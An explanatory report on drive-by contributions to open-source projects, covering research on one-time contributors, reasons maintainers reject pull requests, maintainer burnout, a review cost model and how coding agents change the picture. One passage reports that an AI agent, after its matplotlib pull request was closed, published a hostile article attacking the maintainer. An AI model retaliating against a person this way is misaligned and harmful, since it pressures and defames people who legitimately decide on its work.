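# What open-source maintainers learned from unsolicited drive-by contributions, and what carries over to AI agents

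## What is a drive-by contribution, and what happens to it?

Open-source software has source code that anyone may read, copy and change. Most open-source projects also let anyone propose a change to the official version. Maintainers are the people with the authority to accept these changes and the duty to look after them afterwards. Many proposals come from people nobody on the project knows. A drive-by contribution is a change from someone with no lasting tie to the project, and it is often the only one they ever send. It is usually also unsolicited, meaning that no maintainer requested it and no agreed plan or open issue (an entry in the project's public list of bugs and tasks) called for it.

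Researchers classify people who send changes to a project by how many the project accepts. A casual contributor has had exactly one contribution accepted, while a quasi-contributor has submitted changes but had none accepted. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a count in which casual contributors were about 49% of all contributors to popular projects, though they account for under 2% of the changes.

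Since 2025, coding agents have joined them. A coding agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with access to tools. It searches the code, edits files, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again until it judges the task complete. Many agents can submit the result to a project themselves, and by mid-2026 they were doing so more than 17 million times a month on GitHub, the main code-hosting site.

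### From fork to merge or closure

Suppose someone reading a library's source code notices a misspelled word in a comment, a note in the code that the computer ignores. Nobody has asked for a correction, and the reader can't make one directly because that requires write access, the permission to change the project's repository (its stored code and history). On GitHub, owners, members and collaborators typically have write access, according to *On Wasted Contributions* (Khatoonabadi, Costa and colleagues, 2021). Everyone else is an outsider, who can propose changes but not merge them. *Fork Entropy* (2022) likewise distinguishes core developers, who can commit directly, from external contributors, who have to fork the repository first.

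A fork is a personal copy of the repository. The reader corrects the word there, saves the edit as a commit, and opens a pull request, which is a proposed code change for the project's maintainers to review and merge or close. The pull request page shows the changed lines, a discussion thread, and a merge button for people with write access. In *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, Treude and Baltes (2026) list five functions of a pull request: integrating changes, giving reviewers a place to inspect them, keeping the reasons for them, recording who proposed and approved what, and letting people without write access propose changes. A spelling fix barely needs most of these, but it could not reach the project without the last one.

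Opening the pull request usually triggers continuous integration (CI), the automatic building and testing of each proposed change. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) describes these checks as a gate before merging. Correcting a code comment cannot change how the program runs, so the tests will almost certainly pass, and the maintainer learns almost nothing from the result.

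A person then triages the submission, taking a quick first look to decide whether it gets a full review. They rely on review signals, which are any visible features of a submission that a reviewer uses to infer quality, understanding or commitment, such as a clear description or a history of earlier work on the project. In a full review, the maintainer reads the changed lines, asks questions and may request revisions, which the sender adds as further commits.

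In the end, the maintainer merges the pull request or closes it. Core members can also ignore a pull request and leave it open, as *Replicating and Scaling up Qualitative Analysis using Crowdsourcing* (2017) points out. GitHub uses the label "closed" both for changes that maintainers rejected and for changes that their senders gave up on, so Khatoonabadi and colleagues had to search the discussions for phrases such as "no response" and "stale" to tell them apart. Among 265,325 pull requests from outsiders to ten large projects, they found 4,450 that looked abandoned, but seven of the 100 they read by hand were actually rejections. The most common reasons for giving up were trouble with the reviewers' comments, no review at all, failing CI checks, and conflicts with other changes. Novices gave up more often than experienced contributors.

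Once maintainers merge a change, they are responsible for it. Textualize's *pull requests are cake or puppies* (2023), a post by the makers of a Python framework, compares a new feature to a puppy, which needs food and walks long after the giver has left. A corrected code comment needs no such upkeep.

Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, describes three drive-by pull requests that corrected spelling and grammar in comments. The sender had been almost inactive on GitHub since late 2018 and, as far as Neil knew, had never dealt with the project before. Claude, Anthropic's model, had made the edits and added itself to the commits as co-author. Neil found the changes harmless and correct, but he closed all three pull requests without comment because he did not want a place on the project's contributor list to become a reward for asking a machine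 to fix typos.

Maintainers use "AI slop", the term in Neil's title, for low-value AI-generated submissions. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, define it as low-quality content produced at scale using AI. Neil applied the term to a batch that included edits he thought correct, which is a good reason to treat it as a judgement rather than a measured property of the code.

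### Outsider, unrequested, agent-written

Three facts about a contribution like Neil's vary independently: whether the sender is an outsider, whether anyone requested the change, and whether a person or an agent wrote it. The label "AI spam from a stranger" combines all three. Six of the eight combinations matter for what follows. The other two, in which people with write access write code in their own project, are ordinary development.

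| Sender | Requested? | Written by | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | No | Person | A user hits a bug, fixes it and sends the patch without prior discussion |
| Outsider | Yes | Person | A newcomer takes on an issue that maintainers labelled as suitable for beginners |
| Outsider | No | Agent | A stranger's Claude session corrects the spelling in a project's comments |
| Outsider | Yes | Agent | An agent nobody on the project knows submits code for a listed issue |
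| Has write access | Yes | Agent | A maintainer assigns an issue to GitHub's Copilot agent, which opens the pull request |
| Has write access | No | Agent | An agent that the owners run looks through their code and proposes a clean-up nobody had mentioned |

The fourth row has a well-known example. In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun opened a pull request on matplotlib, a Python plotting library with around 130 million downloads a month. The maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed it, and the agent published an angry article about him, as he recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The article got most of the attention, but the pull request is more relevant here because it was not unsolicited in the usual sense. It answered an open issue labelled "Good first issue", which described a small possible performance improvement (Willison 2026).

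So the maintainers had asked for this work, but not from just anyone. According to *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers*, maintainers leave such issues undone on purpose to give new contributors a way in. Matplotlib also had an intake rule, which is a condition on who may submit changes, how many, or in what form. It required a human in the loop who could demonstrate an understanding of the code.

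Pull requests written by agents don't necessarily come from outsiders. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, tried to identify who had started the agent behind each of some 11,900 pull requests, created between December 2024 and July 2025 in 317 public repositories. Owners or members of the project had started 43.8% of them, collaborators or earlier contributors 32.1%, and people with no formal association 3.7%. The remaining fifth couldn't be traced to anyone. The true share from outsiders must be somewhat higher than 3.7%, because GitHub's "contributor" label means only that the project has accepted someone's work before, not that they have write access. The sample also covers only repositories with at least ten agent pull requests, which probably favours projects whose own developers use agents. Even so, most of the agent pull requests in the sample came from people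 the project already knew.

Cynthia and colleagues compare "core" and "peripheral" developers who use agents. They rank developers by past activity, so "peripheral" does not mean "outsider". They report peripheral developers merging agents' changes, sometimes without any CI checks, whereas an outsider cannot merge changes at all.

Older automation, such as dependency bots, doesn't fit the table well. These bots propose updates to the outside libraries a project uses, following fixed rules within a narrow scope. A project that installs one has asked for updates in general, but not for any particular update.

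### What a specification does for the reviewer

A specification describes what a change should achieve, precisely enough to determine when it is done. It may be a detailed issue, an agreed design, or a test that fails now and should pass afterwards. Each task in SWE-bench, a benchmark for coding agents, comes from a real GitHub issue and counts as done when a set of hidden tests passes, so scoring doesn't require anyone to judge whether the issue was worth resolving.

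A maintainer reviewing requested work is in a roughly similar position. The issue states the problem, so the maintainer can focus on whether the code solves it without breaking something else.

Without an accompanying issue, a reviewer has to work out what a patch is for before judging the code. A maintainer described this problem in a 2016 reader comment on LWN, a news site covering Linux and free software. A patch arrives with no explanation of what it should improve, breaks compatibility in some corner case, and has slightly wrong style. The maintainer can guess the intention and fix the rest, but still not know whether the result does what the sender needed. The commenter would rather have received a bug report with no patch. A bug report describes what went wrong for the user, which the maintainer cannot supply.

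CI can show that a change has not broken behaviour covered by existing tests, but it cannot show whether the project wants the new behaviour.

Spelling fixes are unusual because they don't need a written specification, since everyone agrees on the correct spelling. Neil could see that the edits were right, but he asked "why this, why now?" because the sender had passed over known problems in the code. A written specification normally answers that question too, since someone with a stake in the project thought the task was worth writing down.

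Textualize advises contributors to propose a feature before building it. If the maintainers agree, the change is no longer unsolicited, and if they decline, little work is lost. *respectful open source* (2026) goes further and describes unsolicited pull requests as using up maintainers' limited attention. It suggests that people instead publish their fixes somewhere discoverable and leave it to maintainers to come and look. For a one-word correction, either procedure may take more effort than the fix itself, which is much of the reason drive-by changes arrive unannounced.

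### Written by an agent, or started by one

An agentic pull request is a pull request written by a coding agent, whether or not a person asked for the change. "Agent-initiated change" is a narrower term for a change that an agent proposed without anyone asking for that particular change, even if someone had told the agent to be useful in general.

The finished code may not show whether a person specified the change or the agent chose it, because "Correct the spelling in this file" and "find something to improve in this project" can lead to the same edit. Neil wondered which sort of instruction lay behind his three pull requests and had no way to find out. The matplotlib case is borderline. The agent seems to have picked the task itself, but the maintainers had already written it down, so on a strict reading the change was not agent-initiated. The operator had not yet come forward when Shambaugh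 first wrote about the case, so he did not know who ran the agent or whether that person had pointed it at open-source projects.

Of the 281 AI policies that Hora and colleagues collected from projects and organisations, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions, but bans on fully autonomous agents are still among the most common countermeasures against slop. These bans concern whether a person supervises the agent, which is slightly different from who initiates the change. A person can order a change and never read the result, and an agent can come up with a change that its user studies carefully before sending.

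Most research datasets record whether an agent wrote a pull request, but not whether an agent initiated the change. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes the most widely used dataset, a collection of 932,791 "agent-authored" pull requests by five agents. Its records identify the agent, account, repository and outcome, but have no field for who wanted the change. The dataset adds links to related issues for a subset of 33,596 pull requests in better-known repositories, but it has only 4,923 links, so at most 15% of that subset has one. A missing link is little evidence that an agent initiated the change, because a person may have requested it in a private prompt or a chat message.

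The agents in the dataset also differ in how they get their tasks. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes Copilot as working from issues that maintainers assign to it, whereas Devin, an agent from the company Cognition, can explore a codebase and select tasks itself. AIDev's subset holds nearly 5,000 pull requests from each and puts them all in the same category.

The information mostly never reaches the repository, so better record-keeping by the dataset's makers would not solve the problem. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* that public traces generally lack the initial prompt, unless someone assigned the agent an issue and the issue served as the prompt. The traces also mostly don't show how closely a person supervised the work. *AgentPack* (2025), another collection of agent-written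 changes, also leaves out the original prompts.

Acceptance rates are also hard to compare across agents. Robbes and colleagues cite a tracking site showing that, as of October 2025, projects had merged 86.6% of the pull requests from OpenAI's Codex and 63.2% of Copilot's. Excluding drafts raises Copilot's figure to 93.1%. Codex users tend to revise in private and open the pull request late, while Copilot opens it early and revises in public, so the raw gap is weak evidence of whose code was better.

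The human group in any comparison may also include work by agents. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) can identify agents only by the traces they leave, so it calls its comparison group primarily, rather than exclusively, human-authored. Treude and Baltes warn that projects that turn off pull requests disappear from new samples. If those projects suffered most from unwanted submissions, the remaining data will understate the harm.

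A merge rate for agentic pull requests therefore combines chores that maintainers delegated to agents with unsolicited changes from strangers, probably with many more of the former. It does not measure how often projects accept changes that agents thought of themselves. AIDev's records also stop on 1 August 2025, so they cover agents that newer ones have since surpassed.

Maintainers have to decide about the next pull request using whatever information they can see. They learned to do this with patches from human strangers, who needed some time to prepare even a poor one. GitHub's *welcome to the eternal september of open source* (2026) says that contributions have become easier to create but not to review. Which of the maintainers' habits also work for contributions from agents?

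## Were drive-by contributions worth what they cost?

Before coding agents, maintainers seem to have found drive-by contributions worth the trouble on the whole. The main evidence comes from *More Common Than You Think* (Pinto, Steinmacher and Gerosa, 2016), which studied 275 projects, including the Linux kernel and the web frameworks Rails and Django. These were the 20 most-starred GitHub projects in each of 16 programming languages, minus unsuitable ones such as textbooks. The study merged names that seemed to belong to the same person, then treated anyone with a single commit as a casual contributor.

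By this count, casual contributors were 48.98% of all contributors and wrote 1.73% of the commits. The shares varied a lot between projects. In Capistrano, a deployment tool, casual contributors were 67.76% of contributors and wrote 11.60% of the commits. In the project that develops the Ruby language, they were 5.26% of contributors and wrote 0.01% of the commits.

If these projects had turned away everyone who contributed only once, they would have lost less than 2% of their commits. The share of value lost could have been higher or lower, because a commit can be anything from a punctuation fix to a new device driver.

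### What one-time contributors sent

Pinto and colleagues read a random sample of 384 casual contributions, along with related issues and mailing-list threads where they could find them. Bug fixes were the largest group, at 30.2%, followed by documentation, including typo fixes and translations, at 28.6%, new features at 18.8%, and refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) at 8.9%. The rest updated dependencies, improved error messages, saved computing resources or added tests.

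About 23% of all casual contributions in the 275 projects changed a single line, but a one-line change can require a lot of knowledge. One contributor made a program faster by changing one line in a 595-line file. Another fixed a race condition in Linux, an error that appears only when operations run in a particular order.

A third of the new features in the sample were for Linux, and most of these added support for a particular device. One contributor needed only eight lines to make the kernel recognise a GE Healthcare tracking device, which the maintainers probably didn't own. A commenter on LWN described two similar cases, both kernel fixes made at work. The bugs affected only heavy server hardware that was too expensive for anyone to have at home. The employer allowed no kernel work beyond critical fixes, so the commenter could not have become a regular contributor.

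Most of the bug fixes were probably unsolicited too. Only 28 of the 116 in the sample had a linked GitHub issue, though this is weak evidence because some projects, including Linux, track bugs elsewhere.

Pinto and colleagues also surveyed 197 casual contributors and 64 leading developers of the projects. Nearly half of the casual contributors (90) said they had been fixing a problem of their own. Among the leading developers, 16 mentioned that small peripheral issues got solved quickly, and 13 mentioned bugs that would otherwise never have been found. One said a stranger had sent in a numerical trick that made part of a package about 100 times faster.

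As for drawbacks, 12 maintainers mentioned the time core members spent reviewing newcomers' code, and five mentioned that contributions may go unmaintained. Ten saw no notable problems. The questions were open-ended, so these numbers count only the maintainers who raised a point unprompted, and more might have agreed if the survey had suggested it. Only about one in ten of the contacted maintainers replied.

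A more serious limitation is that the study covers only changes that projects accepted. Maintainers also spent time on patches they refused, which are not included in the 48.98% or the sample of 384. The survey is therefore fairly good evidence of what maintainers thought of the patches they accepted, but weaker evidence of whether they would have recommended reading every patch they received.

### Why counting pull requests changes the answer

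In *Pull Requests or Commits?* (2020), Bertoncello, Pinto and colleagues repeated the count on the same repositories using merged pull requests. By this measure, on average, 66% of contributors were casual, and they made 12.5% of accepted contributions, about seven times their share in the earlier count.

Part of the difference comes from how people divide up their work. Someone who sends one pull request with three commits has contributed once in the ordinary sense, but a commit count treats them as a repeat contributor. The other part comes from core developers' direct commits, which the first method includes in its total and the second leaves out.

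A made-up project with 1,000 commits shows both effects. Core developers pushed 800 of the commits directly, and the other 200 arrived in 100 pull requests. Ten people sent one pull request each and never returned. Five of those pull requests had one commit, and the other five had four. If we count by commits, only the five people with one commit are casual contributors, and they made 0.5% of the contributions, whereas if we count by pull requests, all ten are, and they made 10%.

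Bertoncello and colleagues checked both methods on a sample of 442 developers. The pull request method misclassified 11.3% of the contributors it identified, and the commit method 26.2%.

The 12.5% figure is also a better guide to maintainers' workload, because a maintainer normally reviews a pull request as a unit, however many commits it contains, and a commit that a colleague pushes directly may get no review. But the figure leaves out refused pull requests. If maintainers refuse one-time contributors more often than regulars, one-time contributors account for more than 12.5% of the work that needs reviewing.

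### Review, revision and upkeep

The available figures for how long developers spend on code review cover everyone's work, including colleagues', so they don't show how long a typical drive-by change takes to review. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites 2013 research by Bosu and Carver that put the total at 6.4 hours a week. *Learning to Boost the Efficiency of Modern Code Review* (2021) gives the same figure for open-source projects and 3.2 hours for Google. The median among 100 respondents in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) was about three hours, though a few people reported as many as 16.

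In a January 2025 post called *Why your pull request might not be merged*, one maintainer says that reviewing a pull request takes longer than writing the code from scratch. Even a simple change can need several rounds of feedback, testing and resolving conflicts with other changes. Contributors rarely update the user documentation, so the maintainer ends up writing it. The change may also fail on a platform the contributor never tried.

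That can't be true of every patch. Another LWN commenter mostly received simple bug fixes and welcomed them, except from people who needed days of help to submit a typo fix. The size of a change is a poor guide to how much work it takes to review, because that work depends so much on how many rounds of correction the change needs.

A user who changes a program for private use can keep the change in a fork, but then has to fit it into each new release. The January 2025 post points out that merging the change passes this work from the sender to the maintainers. They have to keep the feature working in later versions, whether or not they use it, and may have to give up other improvements that would break it. The sender's interest usually fades once the original need has gone, which Textualize illustrates with a comparison to a puppy.

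### Work that nobody finished

Some reviews take up time and produce nothing. Khatoonabadi and colleagues examined 265,325 pull requests from outsiders, and 4,450 of them, about 1.7%, looked abandoned. The share ranged from roughly 0.1% in Homebrew Cask, a collection of software installers, to 6% in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. These figures are probably too low, because the keyword search missed cases in which both sides stopped replying.

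To find out why senders had stopped, the researchers read 354 of the 4,450 discussions, with at least two people judging each. Most senders had left without explanation, so the researchers inferred the causes from the last exchanges. A pull request could have more than one cause.

| Side | Probable cause | Share of the 354 |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Difficulty dealing with maintainers' comments | 45.8% |
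| Sender | Difficulty fixing failed CI checks | 20.9% |
| Sender | Difficulty resolving conflicts with other changes | 14.1% |
| Sender | Difficulty meeting formal requirements | 1.4% |
| Maintainers | No timely review | 22.6% |
| Maintainers | No timely answer to a question | 9.3% |
| Maintainers | Approval, but no merge | 6.5% |
| Maintainers | No agreement among reviewers | 4.5% |
| Neither | Duplicate work | 3.1% |
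| Neither | Dependence on a change still to come | 1.4% |

The two sides aren't clearly divided. Conflicts with other changes typically arise because the project's code changed while the pull request waited for a maintainer. One sender offered to keep updating the code, but only if there was some sign that the project would eventually merge it.

In all ten projects, abandoned pull requests had received more responses from reviewers and other participants than the rest. In most of the projects, the predicted chance of abandonment was higher after more than three responses. So when a sender gives up, the maintainers have often already spent more time than usual on the change. This doesn't show that discussion drives people away, since difficult changes tend to need more of it.

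Khatoonabadi and colleagues also wrote to 250 core developers, of whom 16 replied. One said that the team was overwhelmed and that most outsiders' pull requests offered little value for the effort of merging them, so it had given up on them except in rare cases. When the same developer had once tried finishing outsiders' patches, people promptly started asking for help with theirs. Another worked on a project whose contributors were mostly employees and which didn't rely on outside help. Sixteen replies are too few to show how common these views are, but they are a useful counterbalance to the positive survey from 2016.

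Contributors lose time too. According to *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* (2026), researchers have not yet studied how being ignored by reviewers affects people's willingness to keep contributing.

### Stress and burnout

Surveys and interviews describe many maintainers as overworked, but they don't show how much of the overwork comes from drive-by contributions. In a survey published in Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real*, 22% of maintainers had quit maintaining a project and another 36% had considered it. Of these two groups combined, 54% cited other priorities in life or work, 51% cited loss of interest and 44% cited burnout. About a quarter of all the maintainers surveyed therefore gave burnout as a reason for quitting or considering it.

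Some of the pressure comes from routine maintenance. Grams's *Maintainers are spending 3 more time on security* reports on a mid-2024 survey of more than 400 maintainers by Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers. They spent 50% of their project time on day-to-day maintenance and 35% on new features. The survey didn't separate reviewing pull requests from other maintenance, such as writing documentation, answering issues and managing dependencies. heise online's *Many open source maintainers quit* reports that about 48% of the maintainers in Tidelift's 2024 survey did not feel properly valued.

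The psychologist Miranda Heath (2025), in *Burnout in Open Source*, found that responding to requests and reviewing code for a popular project can take hours every day, often on top of a full-time job. She lists six factors that contribute to burnout: difficulty getting paid, workload, unrewarding maintenance work, toxic community behaviour, an excessive sense of responsibility, and pressure to prove oneself. Her evidence is qualitative. According to *Open Source Developers Are Exhausted, Unpaid, and Ready to Walk Away* (It's FOSS), she interviewed seven developers, and most of the written material she analysed came from white men.

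Unwanted patches could add to several of these factors, since a conscientious maintainer may feel guilty about leaving one unanswered. *BurnRiSc* (2026) attributes the risk of burnout in open source partly to unlimited demand from users, who give up nothing by asking. By contrast, someone who sent a patch in 2016 had at least spent time finding the problem and writing the code. Heath describes developers who avoid burnout as putting "as much effort into reviewing code as the author put into writing it". That rule gives a maintainer some protection only if writing code takes effort.

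### When is a review worth the time?

A simple model puts these costs and benefits together. Suppose a maintainer has glanced at a pull request and must choose between reviewing it fully and closing it. The review takes r hours whatever happens. There is a probability p that it ends with a change the project can merge. If it does, the project gains something worth V hours of the maintainers' time and takes on M hours of later upkeep. On average, reviewing pays if

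p(V − M) > r.

Suppose a change is worth 5 hours of maintainers' time, and takes half an hour to review and 2 hours to maintain. These numbers are illustrative, and no study has measured them for drive-by changes. Merging the change gains the maintainers 3 hours before counting review, so reviewing is worthwhile if p, the chance that a patch is merged, is greater than 0.5 / 3, or one in six. A maintainer who reviews five hopeless patches for every good one would break even.

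The answer depends heavily on how long upkeep and revision take. The chance of success, p, has to exceed one in two if upkeep rises from 2 hours to 4, or if upkeep stays at 2 hours but the review takes three half-hour rounds instead of one. If upkeep reaches 5 hours, no chance of success is high enough, because even a flawless patch would leave the project no better off. A correction to a comment needs almost no upkeep, but it may be worth only a few minutes, so a review of a few minutes can use up all its value.

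Under this model, maintainers can also get drawn into reviews that they would not have started. Suppose the maintainer sees after half an hour that the change needs another full hour of review, with a 40% chance of a merge. The first half hour is gone either way, so it makes sense to spend one more hour for an expected gain of 1.2 hours. But the whole review then takes 1.5 hours, which is more than the expected gain. Choices like this, each reasonable at the time, may partly explain the long discussions in abandoned pull requests.

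The studies above don't supply p, because Pinto and colleagues counted only successes and Khatoonabadi and colleagues looked for only one kind of failure. p depends mostly on why maintainers refuse changes, which a separate body of research covers. The formula also considers one pull request at a time, but a maintainer with two free hours may have more worthwhile reviews than they can finish in that time.

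### Cheap help, or work handed to others

People who see drive-by contributions as easy help are often thinking of different beneficiaries than people who see them as a burden. In the model, V is the value to the maintainers, but the sender and other users may get much more out of a change.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company spends 20 hours a year reapplying its own fix to each release of a library. The maintainers value the fix at 1 hour of their time and expect to spend 2 hours on upkeep. Merging it would save far more work than it creates, but the upkeep would fall to the maintainers, who would lose more than they gained even if review took no time. An LWN commenter who used to keep fixes in an employer's own copy of the code, and now sends them to the original project, argued that open source is supposed to work this way. The January 2025 post warned that an unannounced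 feature can look like an attempt to shift the maintenance burden in the same way.

Both are right about some changes. An ordinary bug fix usually serves the maintainers as well as the sender, since the maintainers want the bug gone and the corrected code may need no more upkeep than the broken code did. A feature for one company's unusual setup is more likely to leave the maintainers worse off. In the 2016 sample, bug fixes and documentation made up nearly 59% of casual contributions and new features about 19%, which may be why so many of the maintainers in that survey were content. But the sample included only accepted changes, so the mix among all submissions could have been less favourable.

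The answer also depends on whether maintainers are paid. A maintainer whose employer depends on outside users may count helping those users as part of the job. *Sustaining Maintenance Labor for Healthy Open Source Software Projects through Human Infrastructure* (2024) describes how workloads can grow with a project's community while many maintainers remain unpaid. For unpaid maintainers, helping strangers is closer to donating their time.

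Supporters of drive-by contributions also value them as a path to new maintainers. When an outsider who later became a maintainer sent a first patch, nobody could tell whether a second would follow. In *Same Project, Different Start*, Ouf and Guizani (2026) followed 4,002 newcomers to 330 projects. Half had arrived through events such as Google Summer of Code, which pairs newcomers with mentors, and half had come on their own. Of those who came on their own, 9.6% later joined the core group (the smallest set of people who together write 80% of a project's commits), compared with 12.1% of those who came through events.

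These rates don't apply to drive-by contributors, because Ouf and Guizani included only people with at least three commits. If about half of all contributors stop after one commit, the share of first-time contributors who reach the core is probably below 5%.

Even a small chance of keeping a contributor can matter in the model. Suppose a careful reply has a one in fifty chance of keeping someone who will later save the maintainers 10 hours. That adds 0.2 hours to the expected benefit of a review, whether or not the maintainer merges the patch. With the earlier numbers, the break-even point falls from about one in six to one in ten.

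It is uncertain how much a careful reply can achieve, though. Ouf and Guizani cite research by Steinmacher and colleagues in which a newcomer's first reception strongly influenced whether they stayed. But one-time contributors mostly give other reasons for leaving. *More Common Than You Think* found that 96 of the 197 casual contributors lacked the time for a more active role, while only two complained of an unwelcoming project. *How Are Paid and Volunteer Open Source Developers Different?* (2024) cites a study by Lee and colleagues in which the main reason people gave for stopping was that they saw nothing else to contribute.

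## Why did maintainers turn unrequested changes down?

Maintainers most often say they refused a pull request because somebody else had already dealt with the problem or because the project did not want the change. They mention faulty code less often. *Almost There* (Steinmacher, Pinto and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2014 study in which Gousios and colleagues attributed 53% of refusals to the difficulties of coordinating work at a distance and 13% to technical problems.

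If bugs cause few refusals, better code from strangers would only slightly raise p, the chance in the earlier model that a review ends in a merge.

The studies cover refused pull requests in general, including answers to open issues and sometimes work by a project's own members, and none separates out unrequested changes. Steinmacher and colleagues come closest to studying drive-by contributions, because they looked only at quasi-contributors, people who had submitted changes but had none accepted. They found 10,099 quasi-contributors in 21 popular projects, compared with 14,623 contributors who had at least one change accepted. Of the quasi-contributors, 85% had tried only once. In Bootstrap, a toolkit for building web pages, quasi-contributors outnumbered successful ones by 1,962 to 844.

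### How researchers identified the reasons

Most researchers read the discussion under each closed pull request and assigned the pull request to a category. Gousios and colleagues did this for 350 pull requests drawn from a collection of 291 projects. *Why Did your PR Get Rejected?* (Papadakis, Patel and colleagues, 2020) applies the same method to 231 from Scapy, a Python tool for building and inspecting network packets. *Qualitatively Analyzing PR Rejection Reasons from Conversations in Open-Source Projects* (Gottigundala, Sereesathien and da Silva, 2021) covers 605 from the blogging tool Hexo and the JavaScript checker ESLint. *Why Do Developers Reject Refactorings in Open-Source Projects?* (Pantiuchina, Lin and colleagues, 2022) covers 330 proposals to restructure code in 207 Java projects and includes a survey of 267 developers.

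Reading a pull request shows why it was rejected only if someone gave the reason in writing, so Steinmacher and colleagues also surveyed the people involved. They received replies from 335 quasi-contributors and 21 maintainers, about 7% of those contacted in each group, and then read 263 pull requests as a check. Contributors may know things that never appeared in the discussion, but they may also prefer a flattering explanation.

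For a larger sample, *Mind the Gap* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 5,000 refused pull requests from forks that had become active, independent projects with at least 100 commits of their own. The people behind such forks know the code better than a typical drive-by contributor. Two of the researchers checked 300 of the model's judgements about which changes were worth sharing, but this check didn't cover why maintainers had refused them.

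*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) includes the most recent sample of refused human-written pull requests, a comparison group of 109 from the AIDev dataset.

### Six kinds of reason

Four of these studies give enough detail to sort their results into one list. The categories match only roughly because each team defined its own.

| Reason | 2014 study | Quasi-contributors' answers (2018) | Active forks (2026) | Human group in AIDev (2026) |
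|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate or overtaken | 29% | 24% | 25% | 22% |
| Not wanted | 14% | 31% | 23% | 3% |
| Wrong design | Not separate | 9% | Not separate | 6% |
| Faulty or unfinished code | 14% | 12% | 17% | 1% |
| Broken process | 9% | 8% | 24% | 2% |
| Silence | 15% | 9% | Not separate | 62% |

The 2018 percentages are shares of the 276 reasons that quasi-contributors gave, and "silence" in that column means they blamed maintainers' lack of interest. The columns don't add up to 100% because some cases fit none of the rows. In the 2014 sample, 19% of the pull requests had actually been merged by another route.

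Duplicates make up 22% to 29% in every column, and this is where the studies agree most clearly. Maintainers left one quasi-contributor's fix unmerged, then accepted an identical one from someone else. A maintainer in the same survey complained that people didn't look for existing patches. But searching first doesn't always help, since a project can change while a pull request waits for review.

A change can be correct and new but still unwanted. Someone proposed adding a comma to the documentation of AngularJS, a web framework, but the maintainers preferred the sentence as it was. The maintainers of a media server refused to tidy up badly written code that worked, because any rewrite might introduce bugs.

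Maintainers may share a contributor's aim but reject the change because they think its design is wrong. Pantiuchina and colleagues describe a contributor to Apache Eagle, a monitoring system, who replaced some low-level text handling with regular expressions (compact search patterns) to make the code easier to read. The maintainers rejected the change because the old method was more than ten times faster and the system had to process very large logs.

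Faulty code includes bugs, missing tests and changes that break other people's software. In Spoon, a library for analysing Java code, a contributor followed a standard style rule and marked some classes so that nobody could extend them. This would have broken other programs that extended those classes.

Broken process covers problems with how someone submitted the change, such as choosing the wrong branch or including a long, messy commit history. In Zhu and colleagues' sample, pull requests refused for these reasons contained 47 commits on average, compared with 11 for duplicates. Some projects enforce their rules strictly. Bootstrap, for example, immediately closed pull requests that lacked required tests.

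### Where the categories don't match

Studies of single projects found roughly the same reasons. In Scapy, common reasons included conflicts with other changes, unnecessary functionality, missing tests and contributors who couldn't fix the problems that reviewers found. In Hexo and ESLint, common reasons included unnecessary functionality, conflicting pull requests and inactivity, but code quality was not among the most frequent. Gottigundala and colleagues also found that the leading reasons may vary with a project's size and popularity. Pooled figures can hide this variation, since ten projects accounted for half of the refusals in Zhu and colleagues' data.

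Pantiuchina and colleagues seem to contradict the other studies, partly because of the kind of change they studied and partly because of how they chose their sample. In their largest group, 99 of the 330 pull requests, the changes would have harmed the software, for instance by introducing bugs, slowing it down or making the code harder to read. They studied restructuring, which is supposed to improve code without changing what it does, so a proposal that makes the code worse has no other benefit. They also left out pull requests without reviewers' comments and those whose last comment contained words such as "superseded" or "merged". This removed closures without any review and many of the duplicates, so their percentages can't be compared directly with those of the other studies.

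The answer also depends on whom researchers ask. The quasi-contributors most often mentioned duplicates, whereas the 21 maintainers most often mentioned changes that were not needed (10) and guidelines that contributors had not followed (9). Twenty-five quasi-contributors mentioned maintainers' lack of interest, but no maintainer did. Similarly, 22 developers in the refactoring survey blamed reviewers' behaviour, such as disliking changes to code the reviewers considered their own. Pantiuchina and colleagues had found no such cases by reading discussions, but few reviewers would give that reason in public.

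A single list of factors that predict rejection can mislead because refusals differ so much. Shamsolhodaei (2024), in *Not All Pull Request Rejections Are The Same*, analysed 52,829 pull requests in 3,931 projects and identified twelve kinds of refusal. Characteristics such as the number of changed lines and team size affected some kinds differently from others. This may explain why advice about size seems inconsistent. Zhu and colleagues found very large pull requests among those with process problems, but in most of Steinmacher and colleagues' projects the unmerged pull requests were smaller than the merged ones. Shortening a change makes it easier to review, but won't help if the project doesn't want the change.

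### Were defects really a minor reason?

The main objection to this lesson is that maintainers often close pull requests without explanation. In Nakashima and colleagues' human group, 68 of the 109 closures had no explanatory comment. If most of those changes were faulty, the studies' ranking of the reasons is wrong.

In the 2014 sample, even if every unexplained closure was due to faulty code, technical refusals would still be less common than coordination refusals. Their share would rise from 13% to 28%, compared with 53% for coordination. The AIDev group is much less certain because 68 of its 109 refusals were unexplained. Only seven of the 41 explained refusals (17%) concerned bugs or design. Those two reasons would account for most of the 109 only if they were also behind at least 48 of the 68 unexplained refusals (71%).

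Defects seem unlikely to explain most of the silent closures, although the evidence can't rule it out, because a maintainer may not bother to say what is wrong with a hopeless patch. Finding a bug usually takes some review, which tends to leave comments, whereas a maintainer can recognise a duplicate at a glance. Neil's three closures would also count as unexplained, although he thought the edits were correct. Some silent closures aren't refusals, since Nakashima and colleagues saw contributors open a pull request and close it themselves on the same day without any discussion.

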